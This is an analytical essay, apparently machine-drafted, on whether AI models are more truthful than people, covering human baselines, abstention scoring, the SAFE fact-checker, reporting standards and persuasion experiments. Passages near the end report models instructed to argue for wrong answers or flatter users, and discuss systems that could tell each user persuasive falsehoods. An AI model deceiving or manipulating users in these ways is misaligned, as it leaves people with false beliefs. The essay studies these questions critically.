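The majority is now right about nearly all the ordinary questions and wrong about nearly all the misconceptions, so it scores 75% overall instead of 92%, well below the model's 90%. Adding voters would not help, because a larger crowd would be even more likely to get the misconceptions wrong.

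Statisticians express this loss as an effective number of voters. If ρ is the correlation between two people's results (right or wrong) across the questions, then *n* people provide about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent people. In the example with misconceptions, ρ is one third, so the 23 voters are worth fewer than three independent ones.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes that reports on AI evaluations state assumptions such as independence, how evaluators checked them, and how violations would change the interpretation. For a majority vote, evaluators can check independence simply by counting the questions that most people got wrong. If 23 people vote independently and each is right 64% of the time, the majority should be wrong on about 8% of the questions. A much higher percentage suggests that people share misconceptions, or at least that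 some questions are much harder than others.

An evaluator can also ask a model the same question several times and take the majority answer. OpenAI's research paper on hallucination gives two examples from DeepSeek-V3. When asked three times for the birthday of one of the paper's authors, the model gave three different dates, all wrong. No date would have won a majority, and the disagreement would have been a good reason to abstain. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in all ten attempts, so a majority vote would have produced a false answer. Comparing a human majority with a single answer from a model favours the humans, but using the model's majority answer may not make up for this if the model keeps making the same mistake.

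The appropriate human score depends on what the user would do without the model. Someone who would ask a colleague needs a comparison with the average individual's score. The majority's score is a better comparison for someone who would ask a large online forum and take the most popular reply.

### Scoring "I don't know"

Most AI tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. By that rule, the experts in the opening example fail 23 questions and the model fails 14. But 20 of the experts' failures are abstentions, and the model makes more than three times as many false statements as the experts do.

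Such scoring rewards guessing, as in the example of the stranger's birthday, and is very common. OpenAI's researchers examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine of them mark answers right or wrong, with no credit for saying "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but its scoring guide may rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

The scoring rule can also change what people say. A participant who knows that blanks earn nothing has a reason to guess, even if she would admit ignorance in a conversation. If the experts guess on the 20 questions they left unanswered and get half wrong, they give 13 false answers in total. If the model does the same on its four, it gives 12. The experts then appear slightly less truthful than the model, although nobody's knowledge has changed.

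OpenAI's researchers propose telling test-takers in advance what a mistake will cost. The instructions name a confidence target *t*. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a false answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A speaker whose answer has probability *p* of being right then gains from answering only if

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad\text{that is, if } p>t$$

The table applies this rule to the opening example. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for a target of 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

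| Speaker | No penalty (*t* = 0) | Penalty 1 (*t* = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (*t* = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (*t* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided people | 60 | 25 | −45 | −255 |
| Aided people | 92 | 86 | 74 | 38 |
| Experts | 77 | 74 | 68 | 50 |
| Model | 86 | 76 | 56 | −4 |

The model outscores the experts until the target reaches about 0.56. At 0.9 its score is negative, which is worse than never answering, and the experts overtake even the aided people. For the two OpenAI models tested on SimpleQA, nearly any penalty for false answers changes the ranking. The older o4-mini got two percentage points more right and 49 more wrong, so it falls behind once the penalty for a false answer exceeds about 0.04 points.

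These calculations assume that everyone gives the same answers whatever the penalty, but a speaker who knows that mistakes are heavily penalised should abstain more. The researchers therefore want the instructions to state the target so that a model can act on it. They use the term *behavioural calibration* for answering only when one's chance of being right is above the stated target. Some exams for people have worked similarly, including India's entrance exam for engineering colleges and earlier versions of the American SAT.

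Choosing the penalty is harder. Ideally it would match the harm a false answer does, but that harm varies with the subject and the user, and the researchers consider it impractical to tailor the penalty to each case. They accept somewhat arbitrary targets as long as the instructions state them. Evaluators can make this choice less important by publishing the numbers of correct, false and missing answers, so readers can apply their own penalty. But people and models must have read the same instructions, or the counts will partly reflect who had more reason to guess.

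### A "superhuman" fact-checker

In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), an automatic fact-checker. It uses a language model to split a long answer into individual claims, search Google for each one, and check whether the results support it. The researchers wrote that language-model agents could achieve "superhuman rating performance".

VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking* reports the comparison behind the claim that the system, SAFE, is superhuman. On about 16,000 facts, SAFE gave the same verdict as human annotators 72% of the time. In a sample of 100 disagreements, the researchers found SAFE right in 76.

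If the sampled disagreements are typical, SAFE was right and the annotators wrong on 21% of all the facts (76% of the 28% on which they disagreed). The annotators were right and SAFE wrong on at most 7%. SAFE was therefore at least 14 percentage points more accurate, however often both were right when they agreed. The 95% interval for the 76% runs from about 67% to 83%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The result depends on whoever settled the disagreements being more reliable than both SAFE and the annotators. Ideally, they also didn't know which verdicts were SAFE's.

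The evidence that SAFE outperformed these annotators is fairly strong. But the annotators were crowd workers, people who do small tasks online for pay. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, objected that "superhuman" might mean only "better than an underpaid crowd worker". He compared the claim to calling 1985 chess software superhuman. VentureBeat likewise argued that supporting the claim would require testing SAFE against expert fact-checkers and disclosing the annotators' qualifications, pay and working methods.

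One can calculate from these figures how accurate experts would have needed to be to match SAFE, but not how accurate they would have been. If SAFE and the annotators were always right when they agreed, SAFE was wrong about roughly 7% of the facts and the annotators about at least 21%. An expert would then have to avoid just over two thirds of the annotators' errors to match SAFE. If both were instead wrong about a tenth of the facts on which they agreed, SAFE's error rate rises to 14% and the annotators' to 28%, and an expert would have to avoid only about half of the annotators' errors.

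Errors that SAFE shared with crowd workers would have made it easier for an expert to beat SAFE, but checking only the claims on which the two disagreed cannot find those errors. If crowd workers and a language model both accept a popular falsehood, nobody looks at the claim again, so this method leaves out the cases in which an expert would be most useful.

SAFE and the human annotators may also have used different sources. *VERISCORE* (2024) reports that the researchers evaluated SAFE's verdicts only on biographies from FActScore, an earlier test that checks each claim against one Wikipedia article. If the annotators followed that rule, they were limited to one article per claim while SAFE could search all of Google. Some of their apparent errors would then come from having fewer sources, much as unaided people do worse than aided ones. *VERISCORE* also reports that SAFE did worse on texts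 less focused on particular people and things.

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) describes one of SAFE's own mistakes, in which repetitive and misleading search snippets led it to accept that the film *City of God* had received 50 Academy Award nominations. The paper presents a newer checker, BAFE, which agrees with human annotations more often than SAFE does. This is an improvement only if the annotations are accurate. If they have as many errors as those in the DeepMind comparison, a checker could agree with them more often by making more of the same mistakes.

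SAFE cost about a twentieth as much as the human annotators, who were crowd workers. They were the right comparison group for a developer who would otherwise have hired the same kind of workers to check thousands of claims, and for that developer SAFE was a cheaper and more accurate replacement. Calling SAFE "superhuman" made this a claim about people in general, for which the researchers had no evidence.

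### What published baselines leave out

Many comparisons between people and AI have similar problems. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes machine-learning researchers' approach to measuring human accuracy as "rather casual". It warns that the results are often anecdotal and could lead to bad policy where decisions have serious consequences.

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines used to evaluate foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include today's language models. (This is Kevin Wei, not the Wei of SimpleQA.) They assessed each baseline with a checklist drawn from measurement theory and research on AI evaluation. They concluded that although claims of "super-human" performance are common, existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and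 AI robustly. A careless baseline can be too high or too low, so this conclusion doesn't mean that the models are worse than people.

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, draws on this work and describes several of the failings:

- Model reports state that a system scored "above human average" without saying how expert the people were.
- Samples of participants are often too small, which makes the baseline noisy.
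- Recruitment can introduce selection bias, for example when all the experts come from one research group.
- Evaluators sometimes shorten or alter the test for people to save money, so that the two sides no longer face the same task.
- Tests designed for models may be awkward for people to use.

To address these problems, Wei and colleagues recommend calculating the sample size in advance, planning recruitment with selection bias in mind, and reporting people's and models' scores in comparable statistics with a measure of uncertainty. They also advise giving participants suitable time limits and good incentives. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* makes similar recommendations based on studies that did this well. In one, on object recognition, the researchers showed people and models the same trials, recruited many participants, and tested their materials in a separate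 pilot study.

A fictional model report in STREAM illustrates why the number and background of the participants matter. Fifteen experts average 62%, with a 95% interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. A model that scored 70% would beat the sample's average, but the data would not show whether it was better than such experts in general. The microbiologists in the sample average 71.2% on questions about modifying pathogens, their specialism, but 58.3% on questions about delivery mechanisms. A model that scored 70% on both sets of questions would be about 1 point below these microbiologists on modifying pathogens and about 12 points above them on delivery mechanisms.

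STREAM requires developers to report how many people participated, their qualifications, how they were recruited, how much time they had and what tools they could use. For full marks, developers must also report how they motivated participants, how long a typical question actually took and any signs of poor effort. All of this must appear in the model report, even if someone else collected the baseline and described it elsewhere.

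STREAM covers tests of dangerous knowledge, where bored or badly paid participants can make a model look more dangerous by comparison than it is. In a test of truthfulness, such participants make the model look better. A developer therefore has a commercial reason to correct a low human score on a test of dangerous knowledge, but much less reason to correct one on a test of truthfulness.

Developers who have no human baseline must give readers another way to interpret the score, such as a threshold set by experts or a comparison with another model. STREAM warns that comparing each model only with other models can hide a worrying absolute level. If a new model gives false answers to 20% of questions and its predecessor gave them to 40%, the improvement is large, but 20% may still be too high.

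*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three model reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM reporting checklist and found noticeable gaps. It suggests that developers could close many of them fairly easily by copying each other's best practices. Even full compliance would not guarantee a good baseline, because STREAM assesses only how well developers report an evaluation. A truthfulness baseline also needs to include how often people abstained, but the checklist has no separate item for this.

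### Equal conditions and realistic conditions

Reporting how two tests differ doesn't settle how similar they should be. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues for making them fair by accounting for each side's limitations. He starts from the distinction between *competence*, what someone or something knows, and *performance*, what they do on a particular occasion.

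Babies seem to know that things fall, even though they drop their toys as if they didn't. When researchers show them an object that seems to float without support, they stare at it for longer, as if surprised. They seem to lack only the motor control to act on that knowledge.

Firestone applies the same reasoning to machines. People and machines work under different constraints, which can make them behave differently even when their underlying abilities are alike. A difference in scores is therefore good evidence of a difference in ability only if researchers have removed the relevant constraints, made them equal, or shown that they don't matter.

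Some image-recognition programs confidently label meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. People describing the same pictures in their own words would mention bars and swirls, but the programs had to choose a label from a fixed list. In Zhou and Firestone's experiments, people who also had to choose from a list picked the machine's label more often than chance would predict. Truthfulness tests can create the same kind of difference when they require a model to begin with "True" or "False", since a person in conversation can reply "That depends on what you mean".

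Testing under fair conditions can also confirm that a difference is real. Chimpanzees cannot pronounce English, so researchers raised one among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words but never the grammar, which suggests that his vocal tract was not the only obstacle. Likewise, if a model makes more false statements than people who have the same search engine, answer options and instructions, differences in those conditions cannot explain the gap.

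Unequal test conditions can favour either the people or the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people may get instructions, practice trials and attention checks, while the model gets the question without any examples. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) argues that researchers are quick to suspect that a good score overstates a model's ability, but rarely consider that a bad one may understate it.

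Researchers can also set the human standard too high. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term *anthropofabulation* for judging machines against an inflated idea of human ability. For example, someone might contrast a chatbot's faulty citation with the work of a scholar who checks every reference, even though about one in six quotations in medical papers contains an error. Those who called SAFE superhuman set the standard too low by treating crowd workers as representative of everyone who checks facts.

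#### The objection from realism

Equal conditions can be unrealistic, and Firestone himself grants that equating constraints is sometimes "impossible or undesirable". For example, psychologists who study how rewards affect learning give rats water, children stickers and adults money. If they paid all three groups in dollars, the conditions would be equal, but they would find out little about how rats learn.

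*Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020) shows how testing people and machines on identical materials can mislead. Earlier researchers had shown both groups small patches of photographs. People's ability to recognise the object dropped suddenly once the patch became slightly too small, while the machines' ability declined gradually. But the researchers had selected the patches by testing people. When Funke and colleagues selected patches by testing a machine, its accuracy also dropped suddenly, so the difference had come from using the same human-selected patches for both groups.

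Testing people and AI systems under equal conditions may not reflect any situation that users are actually in. A doctor at work can consult reference books, colleagues and the patient's record. A chatbot may have web search and reply within seconds. Taking all these resources away from both would make the test equal, but patients don't usually depend on a doctor's unaided memory. Giving the doctor only a few seconds per question would also make the test equal, but even less informative. The physicians who wrote replies for HealthBench are a useful baseline for doctors answering written messages, but not for doctors who can examine the patient and ask further questions.

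The distinction between performance and competence matters less to a user than to a psychologist. A false statement can mislead a listener even if the system contained the right information, so a user deciding whom to ask needs to know how each source performs under its normal working conditions. A researcher who wants to know why a model makes errors needs to compare it with people under equal conditions, because otherwise she cannot tell a lack of knowledge from a lack of tools.

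Suppose the model in the opening example had no web search. The equal comparison is then with the unaided people, and the model is clearly more truthful than they are. But a user who would otherwise search the web herself should compare the model with the aided people, who make fewer false statements. Evaluators should run both comparisons if they can. If they can run only one and want to advise users, they should choose the realistic one, since it matches the choice users face.

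### What a truthfulness baseline must report

Anyone who claims that an AI system is more or less truthful than people should state:

- how many people took part, how the evaluators recruited them, and what they knew about the subject;
- what tools, time, instructions and incentives the people had, which version of the model the evaluators tested, and how its conditions differed;
- how the evaluators chose the questions, and whether they removed any because people or models had answered them correctly;
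- how many answers were correct, false or missing on each side, and what both sides knew about the cost of a mistake;
- whether the human score is an average or a majority vote, how much individuals varied, and how uncertain the difference from the model is;
- who marked the answers, whether they knew which came from the model, and how they settled disagreements.

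## Whether being more truthful than people is the right standard

Dario Amodei's guess that AI models hallucinate less than people invites the thought that people can then trust models as much as they trust one another. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. The system makes fewer false statements than a given group of people on a set of questions.
2. Those questions resemble what users ask.
3. The system's errors do no more harm than the group's.
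4. Listeners check both equally.
5. Therefore people may rely on the system at least as much as on the group.

A small formula shows how the premises fit together. Let *f* be the chance that a speaker answers a question falsely, *a* the chance that the listener accepts a false answer, and *h* the harm that follows if she does. Then

$$\text{expected harm per question} = f \times a \times h$$

Under premise 1, *f* is lower for the system. Under premise 3, *h* is no higher, and premise 4 is meant to keep *a* equal. If all three premises hold for the questions people actually ask, the system does less harm. The formula does not count the good that true answers do.

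Even if every premise is true, the conclusion may justify very little trust. The psychology students in the myth study believed more than half of the myths about their own subject, so they deserve little trust on it. A system that does better than they did has earned at least as much trust on that subject as they have.

### Test questions and real questions

Even if an evaluator has established the first premise for a sensible comparison group, the result still comes from a test, and tests of truthfulness consist largely of trivia and popular myths. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of conversations with chatbots, found that even political use is mostly practical, with information seeking, writing and document processing making up 89.5% of the political messages. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a letter from the tax office needs it to read the letter correctly,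 and its score on questions about superstitions is weak evidence that it will.

The form of the questions matters as well as their subject. In Eileen Richter's study, models made about twice as many errors when a brain myth was an unstated assumption in the question. This effect can mislead an evaluator. In an invented example, a model answers 5% of plain questions falsely and 40% of those that contain a false assumption, while people answer 15% and 30% falsely. If one test question in ten contains a false assumption, the model's overall rate is 8.5% and the people's is 16.5%. If half of users' questions contain one, both rates are 22.5%, and if more than half do, people are more truthful.

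Evaluators can make this premise mostly sound by sorting real questions into kinds, testing both people and the AI system on each kind, and weighting the results by how often users ask each kind. This method misses kinds of questions that nobody thought to test. It also gives little weight to rare questions with serious consequences, such as one about the dose of a medicine, so those need a separate comparison.

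### Errors that every copy shares

A person with a false belief misleads only the people who ask him, whereas one model may answer millions, but this difference alone doesn't show that the model's errors are more harmful. Suppose 1,000 people ask the same question, and every source they could ask has a 10% chance of being wrong. If they ask 1,000 advisers whose errors are independent, about 100 people get a false answer. If they all ask one system that always gives the same answer, there is a 10% chance that all 1,000 get a false answer and a 90% chance that nobody does, so the average is also 100.

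Relying on the same AI system weakens second opinions and majority votes. If each adviser is wrong 10% of the time, two independent advisers are both wrong only 1% of the time, but two users of the same system who compare notes are both wrong 10% of the time.

People share errors too, such as the teachers' belief in learning styles, and copies of a system don't always give the same answer. A fair comparison would measure how often two wrong answers match, both among people and among copies of the system. A system's shared errors are also easier to correct, since a developer can fix one for all future users with a single update, while no one can correct a belief held by teachers across the country all at once. But the update doesn't reach people who have already believed the wrong answer and passed it on.

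A shared error may also become more believable as it spreads. A user might read it in a chatbot's answer, then hear it from two colleagues who asked the same chatbot. This is plausible because of the illusory truth effect, in which repetition makes a claim more believable, but laboratory studies of repeated trivia don't establish that it happens with AI errors. It would require the system to give many users the same false answer, and the same person to encounter that answer more than once and believe it more as a result.

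An experimenter could test the last step by randomly assigning people to read a false chatbot answer once, or to read it and then hear it from others who had asked the same chatbot. A third group would read it once and then hear unrelated falsehoods. A week later, all of them would answer the question, with "I don't know" as an option. Outside the laboratory, researchers could pick falsehoods that a new model consistently states, match them with similar falsehoods that it rejects, and survey belief in both before and after its release. If ΔB is the change in the share of people who believe a falsehood, the estimate is

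$$(\Delta B_{\text{stated}} - \Delta B_{\text{rejected}})_{\text{users}} - (\Delta B_{\text{stated}} - \Delta B_{\text{rejected}})_{\text{non-users}}$$

This would capture the whole effect of the model's errors on its users, including first encounters, so the experiment is still needed to isolate the effect of repetition. It would also miss falsehoods that users pass on to non-users. Until such results exist, evaluators have no grounds for adding a repetition penalty to every AI error.

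### How readily people accept false answers

More direct tests count against the premise that listeners check people and AI systems equally. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with an adviser. In one of their four experiments, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant. On the last question, the adviser always disagreed with the participant's answer and was right half the time.

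In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave people a ten-question quiz and paid them for correct answers. They also paid human persuaders for convincing quiz takers to choose an assigned answer, whether it was right or wrong. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the persuader for other quiz takers.

| Adviser | Accepted when true | Accepted when false |
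|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (Jones and colleagues) | 78% | 63% |
| Another participant (Jones and colleagues) | 65% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Liu and colleagues) | 89% | 46% |
| Paid human persuader (Liu and colleagues) | 85% | 35% |

The two experiments are not comparable, because Liu and colleagues' percentages include people who would have chosen the persuader's answer anyway. In their control group, people who took the quiz alone got 70% right. Accuracy was 15 percentage points lower when Claude argued for wrong answers and 8 points lower when a human did.

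A system must be more truthful than people to make up for being believed more easily. With acceptance rates of 63% for GPT-5 and 33% for people, GPT-5 would have to give false answers only about half as often as people (33/63) to leave listeners with the same number of false beliefs. The accuracy losses in Liu's experiment give nearly the same ratio.

That is probably too severe for ordinary mistakes. In both experiments the advisers were trying to persuade, and Jones's human advisers often had to defend an answer they thought was wrong. They succeeded only 26% of the time when they did this, compared with 43% when they argued for a false answer they had given themselves. The second figure is a better guide to how people respond to an honestly mistaken friend, and using it makes the required ratio about two thirds. Both percentages come from small numbers of participants.

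People also accepted more *true* answers from the AI, so their readiness to accept its answers was not simply a fault. In Jones's experiment, their acceptance rate was 32 percentage points higher for true answers than for false ones when the adviser was human, and 15 points higher when it was GPT-5. This suggests they were worse at telling the AI's true answers from its false ones, but the difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant (p = 0.27).

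Jones and colleagues found that users learn from experience if somebody tells them the right answers. In an experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the last question was one that participants had answered correctly and with great confidence. With feedback, the model talked 21% of participants out of their correct answer after it had given four wrong answers in a row, compared with 67% after four right ones. Without feedback, the figures were 48% and 38%, a difference that could easily be chance.

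Liu and colleagues saw some learning within ten questions. Claude's lead over human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by about one point per question. But people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know and may never find out that an answer was wrong.

Neither experiment let participants look anything up, so both measure how people judge an answer on its face. Other studies gave people access to the web, with mixed results:

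- Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, had 90 people choose between pairs of cars using either a search engine or a tool built on GPT-3.5. Accuracy was similar on routine choices. On one choice, where the tool tended to give the wrong cargo space, 47% of its users chose correctly, compared with 93% of those who used the search engine.
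- In *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), people answered fewer health questions correctly when the AI summary above the search results was wrong. Earlier research had found the same with the highlighted snippets that search engines take from web pages, so the prominent position may matter more than the AI.
- *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot's answer was right and worse when it was wrong.
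- *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025) found no significant correlation between using some method of verification and ending up with the right answer.

The car experiment is old and small, and it mixes two effects. People who used the search engine did better partly because they didn't see the tool's false figure, so the experiment shows the total harm of the error rather than a difference in checking between the two groups.

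High acceptance of false answers can still go along with better results overall. Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, describe "cognitive surrender", in which people let an AI system do their reasoning. Their three experiments had more than 1,300 participants, according to Wharton Executive Education (2026). PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that participants in the first one who opened the chatbot followed about 80% of its wrong advice. Accuracy was 46% without AI, 71% when the AI was right and 31% when it was wrong. If the AI is right on a share *q* of the questions, and people go on using it the same way, they do better with it than without it when

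$$71q + 31(1-q) > 46, \quad\text{that is, if } q > 0.375$$

So even these uncritical users would gain on average from an assistant that was right only 40% of the time. But they can't tell which of its answers to reject, so the size of *f* matters far more to them than it would with a human adviser, whose errors they have some chance of catching.

### Stricter standards for AI than for people

Evans and colleagues reject human truthfulness as the right standard, partly because of accountability. Law and social pressure restrain human liars, and both often depend on an intention to deceive. An employee who lies for her company may be personally liable, but nobody can punish a chatbot in the same way, and its intentions are unclear. Evans and colleagues would therefore hold responsible the developer or whoever instructed the system to say something false, depending on who was at fault.

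High standards may also be easier to apply to AI than to people. An AI system could plausibly meet them more consistently, evaluators could monitor it and automate much of the checking, and few people would defend its right to lie as they would a person's. Scale matters too, but here Evans and colleagues are mainly concerned with falsehoods that a system selects because they are effective, for instance after training that rewards clicks. Such a system could tell each user whatever that user is most likely to believe, and tell the truth only to people who know enough to object. An average rate of false statements would conceal this, because a system that is accurate with experts but misleads people who know less can have a lower rate than humans and still do a lot of damage.

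Some of the reasons for holding AI systems to a higher standard than people don't apply to every error. A wrong founding date for a Colombian town, for example, isn't an attempt to manipulate anyone, and the argument from scale is weak for it. The argument that a higher standard would impose little burden applies to all errors, provided the burden really is small.

A standard that penalises only falsehood encourages systems to be too cautious and withhold answers, as Evans and colleagues concede. The harm depends on which answers a system withholds. On SimpleQA, the newer of OpenAI's two small models abstained far more often than the older one but answered almost as many questions correctly, because nearly all of the older model's additional answers were wrong. If a system instead withholds answers that have an 80% chance of being right, users lose four true answers for every false one they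 avoid.

When a system stops answering, its users also look elsewhere. Suppose a system answers some kind of question falsely 15% of the time, and it stops answering because a regulator allows at most 10%. If its users then ask acquaintances who are wrong 20% of the time, and trust those answers just as much, the stricter standard has left the users with more false beliefs.

The other drawback is that someone has to decide what is true. A government or party might want to control a body that can penalise false AI statements, and could use it for censorship or propaganda. Even an honest body could entrench the current view of a question and make it harder to correct later. To reduce both dangers, Evans and colleagues recommend limiting the rules to egregious untruths, allowing AI systems to propose unconventional theories, and not tying adjudicators too closely to their own earlier decisions.

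These safeguards conflict with a strict standard. Enforcing a rule against saying that vaccines contain microchips takes little judgement, but enforcing very low error rates on economics or nutrition requires someone to settle many disputed questions. The case for requiring AI systems to be more truthful than people is therefore much stronger for claims that anyone can look up than for claims on which informed people disagree.

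### The source the user would otherwise have consulted

A rival standard compares the system with what a particular user would have done without it, rather than with people in general. She might have used a search engine, asked a pharmacist, or gone without an answer. The system meets this standard if it leaves her better informed than she would otherwise have been. This extends the realistic comparison that an employer or patient needs, from what the sources say to what the user believes afterwards. The measurement then reflects how readily users accept answers and how often they check them, so evaluators don't have to assume that these are the same for every source.

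*Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (2025) compared AI responses with web search results, using questions that teachers in Sierra Leone had put to an AI system. For 100 of these questions, other teachers rated either the AI's response or the text of a page picked at random from the top five search results, without knowing which they had. They found more inaccuracies in the search results. Rating a single random page is unfair to web search, because a searcher can skip a bad page and read the next one. The ratings also don't show what the teachers who asked the questions would have come to believe.

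One objection is that a bad system passes if the alternative is worse. For someone whose only other source is a rumour-filled chat group, a chatbot that is wrong a quarter of the time may be an improvement. That comparison is the right way to decide whether she should use it, but it doesn't excuse a developer who could easily have halved the errors. A system can therefore meet her standard and fail that of Evans and colleagues.

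The alternative to a chatbot also changes over time. Search engines now put AI summaries above their results, so comparing a chatbot with a search engine increasingly means comparing two AI systems.

#### The AI Security Institute's experiment

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) applied this standard to politics in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first surveyed 2,499 adults just after the July 2024 general election. Among chatbot users, 32% had asked a chatbot about politics or current affairs in the previous four weeks, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters.

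In the main experiment, 1,147 participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. They then researched two of the four topics, chosen at random, and rated the statements again. The other two topics served as a control for changes caused merely by answering twice. For the research, 584 randomly chosen participants used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model, and the other 563 used a search engine.

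Both groups became better informed. Agreement with true statements rose by 0.13 points in the chatbot group and 0.08 in the search group, and agreement with false ones fell by 0.18 and 0.10 respectively. In the statistical model, which compares researched topics with the control topics, research improved people's ability to tell true from false by 0.26 units (95% interval 0.19 to 0.32). The difference between chatbots and search was 0.02 in the chatbots' favour (interval −0.09 to 0.13). Chatbot users took 18 minutes on average, and search users took 20.

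The experiment found no difference between the two methods and rules out a very large one, but the paper's title claims more than that. Luettgau and colleagues had decided beforehand to treat any difference between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible. To establish that the methods are equivalent, the whole interval would have to lie inside that range, but it extends beyond both ends. Relative to the average effect of 0.26, the data allow for chatbots being anywhere from about a third less effective than search to about 50% more effective.

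It also can't show how truthful the chatbots were, because nobody counted their false statements. People may have learned as much from them because the answers were mostly right, or because the few errors were on points that the 16 test statements didn't cover. A rare but serious mistake would barely change an average over well-known political topics. There was no later test of what participants remembered.

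Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one country, one election and a few models in short sessions. The chatbots mostly lacked the web search that is now standard, and they meant the search condition to represent searching without AI. AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* adds that the pattern may change with newer models.

A separate experiment with 1,711 people tested GPT-4o with instructions to flatter users' existing views or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction had a detectable effect on what people believed. Persuasive models succeeded in the quiz experiments, possibly because the model there argued for one specific answer to one question, while here participants steered their own research on a broad topic. *How do AI models persuade?* describes AISI's later and much larger study of persuasion, with 19 models and more than 76,000 participants,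 but that study concerns political attitudes, where there is often no false answer to accept.
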